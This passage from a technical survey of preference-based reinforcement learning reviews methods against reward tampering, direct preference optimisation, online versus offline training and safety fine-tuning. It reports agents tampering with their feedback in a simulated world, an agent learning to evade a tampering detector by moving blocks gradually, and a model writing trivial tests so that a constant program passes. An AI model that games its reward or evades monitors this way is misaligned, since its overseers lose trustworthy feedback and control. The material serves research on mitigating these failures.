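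Suppose an assistant can either help, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 5 to whatever feedback comes next.

| What the agent asks about | What the agent did | Feedback on helping | Feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action it carried out | The same action | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| A separately drawn action | Helped | 1 | 0 |
| A separately drawn action | Tampered | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

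With ordinary feedback, tampering scores 5 and helping scores 1. With decoupled feedback, tampering raises the scores for both actions by 5, so helping scores 1 more than tampering whichever action the agent took. The agent can still tamper and corrupt its feedback, but it no longer has a reason to prefer tampering.

In the policy-gradient version, the update is:

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇log π(k|s)

Here d̃ is the feedback that the agent receives, including any corruption, and θ stands for the policy's parameters. Since ∇log π is the same as ∇π/π, this is the basic COACH update with the action the agent asked about in place of the one it carried out. If δ(s,k) is the person's true approval and c is the amount that tampering adds, the average update direction is:

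E[ (δ(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s) ] = E[ δ(s,k) ∇log π(k|s) ] + E[c] E[ ∇log π(k|s) ]

The last term splits into a product of two averages because c depends on the action carried out, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The average of ∇log π(k|s) is zero, because raising the probability of one action must lower those of the others by the same total. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update.

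Suppose the assistant is equally likely to help or tamper, and θ is a single number that makes tampering more likely as it rises. With ordinary feedback, the average update is ½ × 5 × ½ − ½ × 1 × ½ = 1 times the learning rate, towards tampering. With decoupled feedback, the average answer is 2.5 for tampering and 3.5 for helping, so the average update is ½ × 2.5 × ½ − ½ × 3.5 × ½ = −0.25 times the learning rate, towards helping. This is the same average update as if tampering were impossible. Individual updates are noisy, because the 5 that tampering adds to the feedback is larger than the difference of 1 that the agent has to learn.

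This version is on-policy because both actions come from the current policy, even though the agent may never carry out the action it learns about. Safe SARSA handles interruptions similarly, by updating with the action the agent would have taken if nobody had intervened.

### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

The Q-learning version keeps a table of approval estimates and moves one entry after each answer:

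Q(s,k) ← Q(s,k) + α[ d̃ − Q(s,k) ]

The target contains no estimate for the next state because the discount factor is 0. Drawing the two actions separately isn't enough here because both draws depend on a table that keeps changing. When the table favours tampering, the agent tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so it tends to ask about tampering when the feedback is inflated.

For example, suppose the table favours tampering half the time and helping the other half, and each draw picks the favoured action with probability 0.9. Then 90% of the questions about tampering occur while the agent tampers with probability 0.9, and the other 10% occur while it tampers with probability 0.1. The average corruption in the answers to these questions is 5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 4.1. For questions about helping, it is 5 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.9. The average feedback is therefore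 4.1 for tampering and 1.9 for helping, so tampering looks better even though it is the wrong action.

The remedy is to divide the learning rate by the probability of asking about k, a form of importance weighting. Each answer to a rarely asked question then produces a larger update, the average corruption becomes 2.5 for both actions, and helping has the higher estimate, 3.5 compared with 2.5. Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction, the differences between the table's estimates converge to the true differences in approval.

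They tested this on a two-action problem like the one above, with a corruption of 10 instead of 5. In 98 of 100 runs, the corrected method favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. Without the correction this happened in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval it never did. The policy-gradient version reached the same threshold in 95 runs with decoupling and in none without it.

### Tampering in a simulated world

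The researchers also trained neural-network agents in REALab, a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return on the main task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
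| Q-learning, approval of the action carried out | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards sent directly, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for disturbing them without an incentive. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched this baseline. Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with approval and one-step optimisation, before decoupling was added. Without decoupling, agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they often used one that lay on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

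Each figure is the average of two runs. The approval came from a program that used value estimates from the agent in the last row and was not designed to penalise tampering. On another task, where the approval did penalise tampering, agents with ordinary approval tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling could not reduce it by much.

Detecting tampering worked much less well. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent that wasn't in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, ending the episode whenever the detector's confidence exceeded 50%. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

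### When the corruption depends on the question

The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails when an action specifically raises its own feedback, for example when an assistant's flattery persuades the user that flattery is useful.

Suppose tampering adds 5 to answers about tampering but nothing to answers about helping. If the assistant tampers 10% of the time, the average feedback on tampering is 0.5, below the 1 for helping. If it tampers 30% of the time, the average is 1.5, which is higher than for helping. Decoupling therefore steers the assistant away from tampering if it starts out tampering less than 20% of the time, and towards tampering if it starts out above that. The researchers suspect that their method could still work when such actions are rare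 enough, but they leave a proof to future work.

A rating scale with a maximum also breaks the assumption, though less seriously. If 5 is the highest score, tampering pushes the answers for both actions to 5. Helping still has the higher average if the assistant sometimes doesn't tamper, but the difference shrinks as tampering becomes more common.

Decoupling also can't correct a judge who would approve of the wrong action anyway. The simulated therapy users wanted encouragement before the chatbot had said anything, so they would still favour encouragement if asked about a reply it hadn't sent. In the booking task, a user who can't see the error will approve of a message confirming the booking, whether or not the chatbot sends it.

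### Asking about behaviour before it happens

An agent with decoupled approval still carries out actions during training, some of which may do harm. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that instead asks people about behaviour the agent has only simulated. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. The data for this model can come from any policy, provided they cover enough of the environment, because they only have to show what follows from each action. The method then uses the model to generate trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent acts in the real environment only after a reward model has learned from these labels.

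To choose a trajectory τ, the method maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The second term favours trajectories that are realistic according to the environment model, and λ sets its weight. J measures how useful the person's answer is expected to be. The method uses four versions of J, which respectively favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike the ones already labelled. High predictions are worth checking because the agent will seek out whatever the reward model overrates.

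In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real trajectories never learned where the trap was, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

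The researchers chose the starting points to make this difference visible. When they tested the agent from its original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. They supplied the rules of movement on the map instead of having the system learn them, and a program with access to the true reward gave the labels.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena so the system could learn to predict what the agent would see. People then spent 10 hours watching predicted video clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. In an arena with open edges, the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes. The agent collected two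 of the three apples on average.

Simulated behaviour can't influence judges before they see it, and it can't move the blocks that carry the feedback. But the reward model will discourage tampering only if people recognise it in the clips. Rahtz and colleagues built a second arena with blocks like those in REALab, and told the contractors to give negative scores to behaviour near them. Decoupled approval can work even when judges don't recognise tampering, but only if the tampering affects all answers equally. The two methods could be combined, since their weaknesses differ.

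### Judging new data by the agent's current values

Another approach accepts that some feedback will be corrupt and tries to keep it out of the training data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, add a check to off-policy methods that learn from stored transitions. When a new transition brings a surprising reward, the system makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. The system then scores the resulting policies by the original agent's current estimates:

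Ĝ = Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ,aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ,aₙ), summed over the first n steps

R̂ is a model of the reward, fitted to the data so far, and Q is the current value function. The agent keeps the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the copy that did not.

Suppose the assistant's reward model assigns 1 to helping and 0 to tampering. The assistant tampers once and receives a 5. A copy that trains on this record learns to tamper, so the current reward model gives it 0 per step. A copy that doesn't train on the record keeps helping and gets 1 per step. The assistant therefore discards the record. If the earlier data had already contained a 5 for tampering, the reward model would have learned to reward tampering, and the assistant would have kept the new record too.

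The method therefore needs initial data without tampering. In one test environment, an agent is rewarded for pushing a box upwards, but it can also press a faulty button that gives a reward of 5 and leads it to push the box down. With no clean data, the method did no better than ordinary Q-learning. After 300 training steps in a version without the button, it avoided the fault in all runs. The designers could build such a version because they knew about the fault. In three simulated movement tasks, random actions almost never triggered the fault, so data from random behaviour were clean enough.

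Across these tasks and four small grids, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Freezing the initial reward model did equally well in five of the seven tasks, so the check made a difference in only two. The check also slowed training on the movement tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. Most experiments used the real environment to score the two copies, which would be unsafe or impossible in many applications.

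Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated returns of both copies are within ε of the true ones, accepting a transition can't make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. The guarantee is weak when the current values are wrong, which is when people most need to correct them. If a robot's reward model ignores broken vases and a person gives the robot −5 for breaking one, the copy that learns from this will take a longer route around the vases. That route scores lower under the current values, so the robot would discard the correction for the same reason the assistant discarded the corrupt 5. The experiments used programmed rewards, so they didn't test this.

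### Judging actions without seeing their results

Decoupled approval makes the judge's job harder, because the judge has to imagine the result of an action that the agent didn't take instead of looking at what happened. ReQueST can show a predicted result, but only after learning a good enough model of the environment, which took most of the human time in the study by Rahtz and colleagues.

The judge also has to know how the agent will behave afterwards. For the can-collecting robot, the better action on a high battery depended on its later behaviour, so a judge who assumes optimal behaviour will approve of the wrong action if the robot is careless. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval should ideally depend on the agent's current policy, and that people may find this an unnatural way to give feedback.

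The agents needed roughly 100 million steps, each with its own question. A person who took one second per answer would need more than three years without a break to answer them all. In practice, most of the answers would have to come from a reward model.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Each step earns an immediate reward plus a judge's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and training ignores all later rewards. In one task, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a program that always returned that output would pass. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

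The judge's estimate must not depend on what happened after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues allowed this, the model could again learn to set up high scores for later. The restriction rules out much of the evidence people normally use to judge a plan. It also means the agent won't learn good strategies that its judges can't foresee, like the Go move by AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think the risks are still too limited to justify the loss of performance. They also point out that it can't prevent sycophancy within a single response, since the model can still say whatever the judge likes to hear.

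Larger actions are easier to judge. Few people could say whether a robot should turn a joint by two degrees, but many could say whether it should fetch a cup. But Uesato and colleagues note that a single large action can contain a long sequence of small ones, some of which may tamper with the feedback without the judge knowing.

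## Language models trained on their own responses or on stored ones

Developers often fit a reward model to human comparisons and then use it to score a language model's new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model on stored comparisons without a separate reward model or new responses. DPO is therefore offline. It is also off-policy, because even if the model itself wrote the stored responses, it differs from the version that wrote them once training begins.

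### How direct preference optimisation works

The method has the same KL-penalised objective as the chatbot studies, so the best policy is again proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Here x is the prompt, y the whole response, r the reward, β the strength of the penalty and π_ref the reference model, normally the model before this training. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

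r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference because it is the same for all responses to one prompt.

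The example with three chatbot replies shows how the probabilities encode the reward. The best policy gave the ordinary reply 46% of the time instead of 70%, and the friendly one 53% instead of 29.9%. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability by the penalty strength, which was 2, gives about −0.85 for the ordinary reply and 1.15 for the friendly one. These values differ by 2, as do the two replies' rewards.

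DPO works backwards from people's choices to these probabilities. If y₁ is the response a person preferred and y₂ the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is:

−log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Suppose instead that the preferred response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. The difference is 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46. The loss falls further, to 0.489, even though the model now gives the preferred response a tenth as often as it did at the start, because the loss depends only on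 the difference between the two logarithms.

Each DPO update is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ranking, so pairs it already ranks correctly have less influence. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO at summarisation, short dialogue and sentiment control.

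Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting the comparisons on responses sampled from the reference model. But developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues advise these developers to first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between it and the model that produced the data.

### In what sense the model is a Q-function

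DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the method learns at the level of tokens. The state s is the prompt with the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. For any reward, the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies:

π(a|s) = exp[ (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ], where V(s) = β log Σᵦ exp[ Q(s,b)/β ]

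A language model turns its logits into probabilities in the same way, with β as the sampling temperature. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal action values for some reward, even if nobody has trained it on preferences. That reward may be erratic and useless. DPO adjusts the logits so that the reward they imply fits people's choices.

The same equations show how a judgement of a whole response becomes credit for single tokens. When the rewards along a response are added up, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the value of the prompt plus the sum of β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] over the tokens. The prompt's value is the same for the two responses being compared, so it cancels in the comparison. Each term in the remaining sum is the token's advantage under the best policy.

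These values describe the model itself, which is an optimal policy for the implied reward. They predict how much people will like a response only if the comparisons were enough to determine what people want. DPO also doesn't bootstrap, since it compares its estimates with recorded choices instead of other estimates. This removes one of the three elements of the deadly triad. The problem of unrecorded actions remains, because the loss doesn't directly constrain responses outside the dataset.

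### Drift and over-optimisation

To compare training on stored responses with training on new ones, researchers need a measure of how far each method has moved the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. They wanted to know how far a model can move before further training on a reward model makes it worse. Having people judge quality at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and checked its gold score.

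The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made the model stop at a smaller KL divergence but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspect this result is sensitive to the settings.

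DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, and the same formula fits it.

More comparisons allow a model to drift further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on drift, measured as KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the gain by about 41%, but only if the limit on drift doubles too. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Its derivation assumes that developers choose the pairs of responses in advance, without knowing which responses will matter, so it doesn't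 cover judgements collected on the model's latest behaviour.

### One loss and two sources of responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares stored and newly generated responses in a controlled experiment. It uses four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side.

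As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a large model took the place of human raters. The researchers trained this preference model, which had 11 billion parameters, on the human comparisons and used it to relabel all the stored pairs. The offline version of the 770-million-parameter language model trained on these pairs. The online version generated two responses to each prompt with its current weights, and a smaller preference model trained on the relabelled pairs picked the better one.

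Both versions minimised the same loss, IPO, which multiplies the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss by β and penalises the result's squared distance from ½. With β = 0.1, the target for the difference is 5, so training aims to make the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's about 150 times what it was at the start.

The online version had no extra information from people, and the labels on its new responses came from a less reliable judge than the labels on the stored pairs, so it was not obvious that generating new responses would help. In the Atari experiments on passive learning, by contrast, the active agent saw the true rewards of whatever it tried.

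The researchers then used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge how often each version's responses beat those of a strong fixed baseline. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The online version reached a higher peak on every dataset and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap in peak quality was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Extra tuning doesn't explain the online version's advantage, because the researchers tried only one setting for it and many for the offline version.

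Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than generating n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. The higher peaks are the stronger part of Tang's evidence because they don't depend on how one measures drift.

### Five possible explanations

The online version trained on a wider variety of responses, so Tang and colleagues first tested whether coverage explained the gap. They saved all of its training data and gave it to an offline learner in random order. In the original order, this data would have reproduced the online run. In random order, it was little better than the ordinary stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Having the right responses in the dataset was mostly not enough, because the model also had to train on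 them at about the time when it would have generated them itself, although a little shuffling did no harm.

Another possibility was that the stored responses were not good enough. The researchers had the fully trained online model write new pairs, which were much better, and trained the offline version on those. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. In theory, the offline method should improve on whichever policy wrote the data, but the theory assumes that this policy could have written any response. A trained model's responses cover only a small part of what the starting model might write.

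The third explanation concerned the ability to judge responses. A language model can serve as a classifier if one checks which of two responses it has made more likely relative to the starting model. The separate preference models classified 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline language models peaked at about 70%. But among the offline models, higher accuracy did not go with better responses. The online models wrote the best responses, yet they classified fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly. A developer who chose between the online and offline models by their accuracy on stored comparisons would therefore have picked the one that wrote worse responses.

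Changes in the responses' probabilities may explain this. Training made the preferred stored responses less likely in every version, most of all in the offline one. As in the second DPO example above, the offline model often lowered the loss by making both responses less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one. If the model would almost never have written either response, it can change their ratio 150-fold and still write almost the same things as before. The online version trains on responses it is likely to give, so changing their probabilities directly changes its behaviour.

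New responses didn't protect the online version from over-optimisation, because its preference model still became less accurate as training went on.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one, by using a loss that only imitates the preferred response. The gap remained on most of the data, though it nearly vanished on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap when the model only imitates.

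Finally, larger language models might not need to train on their own responses. In models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the original stored pairs narrowed slowly but did not close. Training on the shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three tasks in this test.

Offline training did benefit from data close to the starting model. Pairs in which the starting model had written at least one response worked better than pairs from two later versions. The original stored pairs were also hard to improve on, probably because the researchers had first trained the starting model to imitate both responses in every pair.

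Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public datasets and an artificial setting, which may affect how hard the preferences were to learn. They also acknowledge that they didn't test the strongest models of the time. They don't conclude that offline methods must do worse. If developers keep replacing the stored data with responses from newer versions of the model, offline training effectively becomes online training.

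### Stored responses early, own responses later

A model's own responses are not much use for training if they are all poor. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds, each time using either stored responses from a public dataset or responses the model had just written. The same preference model labelled all the pairs of responses. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of each model's responses that beat a reference model's on a standard test.

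| Training data | Llama-3, 8 billion | Zephyr, 7 billion | Phi-2, 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses, while Phi-2 always did better with stored ones. Zephyr gained more from stored responses in the first round, when they raised its score by 12.7 points, compared with 5.6 for its own responses. After a round on stored responses, it gained more from its own, which raised the score by another 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored responses.

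Sun and colleagues propose that a model passes through two stages. Early on, it rarely writes good responses and learns most from varied ones that show what people prefer. Later, it benefits more from high-quality responses. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. This training raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points as a first round and by 8.6 points as a second round after one on stored data, as the proposal predicts. But training on Zephyr's own responses worked better in that second round, so quality may not be the whole explanation.

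The researchers also give developers a test for choosing training data. A preference model compares the model's own responses with the stored ones, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. A score above 0.5 favours the model's own responses. The starting versions of Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 scored 0.62, 0.40 and 0.23. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr scored 0.58 but gained more from stored data, so the test was wrong in that case. With a different loss, Llama-3's performance fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it moved from stored responses to its own, which the two-stage account does not predict.

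These results are compatible with Tang's. His team's starting models had already learned to imitate the stored responses, so they may have been past the point where stored data help most.

The choice of loss also affects how well training on stored data works. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) prove a bound on how far the learned policy can be from the best one that this kind of training could reach. The bound is looser when the data cover that best policy's responses poorly, and tighter when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum. Curvature matters because, when the loss is flat, a policy can be far from the best one and still have almost the same loss.

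DPO's loss becomes flat once the difference between the two responses is large, while a squared loss such as IPO's has the same curvature everywhere. In an experiment on summaries with a 770-million-parameter model, DPO improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. By the end, its curvature had fallen to 0.00066, and both responses in the stored pairs had become extremely unlikely. With the squared loss, whose curvature stayed at 2, performance peaked at about the same time and did not fall. Tang and colleagues used the squared loss, so this collapse can't explain the gap they found.

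Poor coverage is harder to fix than the loss, because small differences at each token add up over a long response. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of the Gemma chat model.

In *CROCO*, a multilingual study, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) also found that data from another model worked less well than the model's own responses. They had a 9-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best response with a clearly worse one for DPO. Training the model on these pairs raised its average benchmark score in 10 of 14 settings, which covered seven languages trained separately or together. The largest gain was 3.6 points, in Italian. When a 3-billion-parameter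 model wrote the responses instead, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and in several settings the score did not improve or fell slightly.

The researchers attribute this to who wrote the responses, not to their quality. But they tested only one other source of data for this model, and it was a third of the size, so its responses may also have been worse. In the joint training, the model's own responses did better in five of the seven languages. The gain of 1.7 points was for Danish, where the model's own responses gave 1.1.

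Zhang and colleagues generated all the responses before training began, so the data were on-policy only at the start. They also tried generating new responses throughout training. On Danish tasks, the fixed dataset raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suspect that online training amplified flaws in the reward model. They call the result suggestive, and the test used one language and only 16 responses per prompt. Tang found the opposite, so a developer can't assume that newer responses are always better when the judge stays the same.

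### Responses from slightly older weights

Training that developers call on-policy is often slightly off-policy. A large model can take a long time to write a response, and responses vary in length, so processors stand idle if every update has to wait for the slowest response. Asynchronous training reduces this idle time by having some processors generate responses while others update the weights. By the time the model trains on a response, its weights may have changed several times. The number of updates between writing a response and training on it is the response's staleness, or policy lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that this lag builds up both while the model is writing and while the finished response waits to be used for training.

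PPO and its relatives allow for old data with a clipped importance ratio. For each token, the ratio ρ is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. If A is the token's estimated advantage, training maximises:

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.20. If the current weights give it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. With an advantage of +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. This is a constant, so a small change in the token's probability doesn't affect the objective, and the token has no effect on the update. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. That value still depends on the token's current probability,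 so training lowers that probability.

| Current probability | Ratio | If the advantage is +1 | If the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.1 | Training raises it | Training lowers it |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | No effect | Training lowers it |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | Training raises it | No effect |

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a token's probability further from its old value once it has moved by more than 20%, but still lets training bring it back. The KL penalty instead limits how far the model moves from the model before training. A model can stay close to its recent versions at every update and still drift far from where it started.

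Correcting each token separately removes only part of the mismatch, but multiplying the ratios over a whole response would bring back the high variance of importance weighting. The advantage can also be out of date. Suppose a model has written the first step of a proof, and would complete the proof 30% of the time with its old weights but 80% of the time with its current ones. Reweighting the tokens of the first step leaves the estimated success rate at 30%. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the importance weights and the advantages, and finds that a setting for one correction can help or harm depending on the setting for the other.

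Small lags seem to do little damage. In data from *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous training system, 58.9% of the responses with no lag were correct, compared with 55.6% of those with a lag of one update. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. This shows that slightly stale responses are no less likely to be correct, but not that they are equally good to learn from. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* tested learning directly and found that allowing a larger lag slowed improvement early in training.

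At larger lags, the result depends heavily on the method. *GAC* (2026) reports average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 53.8% when trained with no lag. With a lag of 16 updates, it scored 4 to 5 points lower using existing methods for stale data, but 53.7% using a new method that controls the direction of the updates. At a lag of 32, the new method remained stable, but training collapsed with GRPO, a common variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

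The collapse may be predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with a lag of 32 followed almost identical curves and collapsed in the same batch of responses, regardless of random seed. *COPC* extends the tolerable range to a lag of 64 and trains 1.7 times as fast as PPO without any lag. On an information-search task, it stayed stable throughout training, while most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed so late in the run that a developer who stopped testing early could have missed it.

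A lag of 16 or 32 is not a general limit, because the number of updates only roughly measures how much the policy has changed. Sixteen small updates may change the policy less than two large ones. *Stale but Stable* (2026) therefore adapts the width of the clipping range to the staleness of the data, which improves performance when the data are very stale.

Most of these measurements come from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check each answer and the reward for an old response stays accurate. They don't show how much lag is tolerable when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, which can become less accurate as the language model changes. The closest evidence is Tang's shuffling experiment, where a preference model labeled the data and small changes in the order of the data did no harm.

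## Safety training on answers written by other models

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests requires examples of good and bad answers, which can come from the model itself, people or a stronger model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO made models safer when they trained on their own answers, even though a stronger model usually writes better refusals.

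The researchers trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model had first learned to imitate 100,000 example answers, half of them from a safety dataset. The researchers then assembled seven sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained each model on each set. They gave every trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

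| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 22% |
| Preferred by people | Rejected by people | 27% | 26% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 50% | 55% |
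| Preferred by people | Model's own | 64% | 57% |

Each of the six models had its lowest rate when trained on its own answers. A second set of harmful prompts produced a similar pattern. With only 100 test requests, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be.

General ability hardly depended on which models wrote the answers. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, each model's average score varied by no more than two points. This comparison used pairs built from general prompts, so it doesn't show whether the safety-trained models kept their general ability.

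The worst results came from mixing sources within a pair, not simply from using outside answers. The two sets with human-preferred answers share those answers and differ only in the rejected ones. The average attack success rate was 26% when the rejected answers also came from the original dataset and 57% when the model wrote them.

Labelling may explain part of this gap. In the three mixed sets, the model's own answer was labelled worse because the model wrote it, even if it was a sound refusal. A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the model's own set and in the set from 11 models, so comparing those two is a fairer test of the source. The difference between them is smaller, 14% against 22%. The results don't include rates from before the preference training, so they don't show whether the mixed pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to help.

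The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a simpler measure that counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a standard refusal phrase. By this measure, training on pairs from all 11 models worked at least as well for every model as training on its own pairs. But an answer can be harmless without containing such a phrase, so GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable.

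### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues think that mixed pairs let a model learn who wrote an answer instead of what makes it safe. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features of a text, could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. During training on these pairs, the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, yet the trained models still gave fully harmful answers to about half of the test requests.

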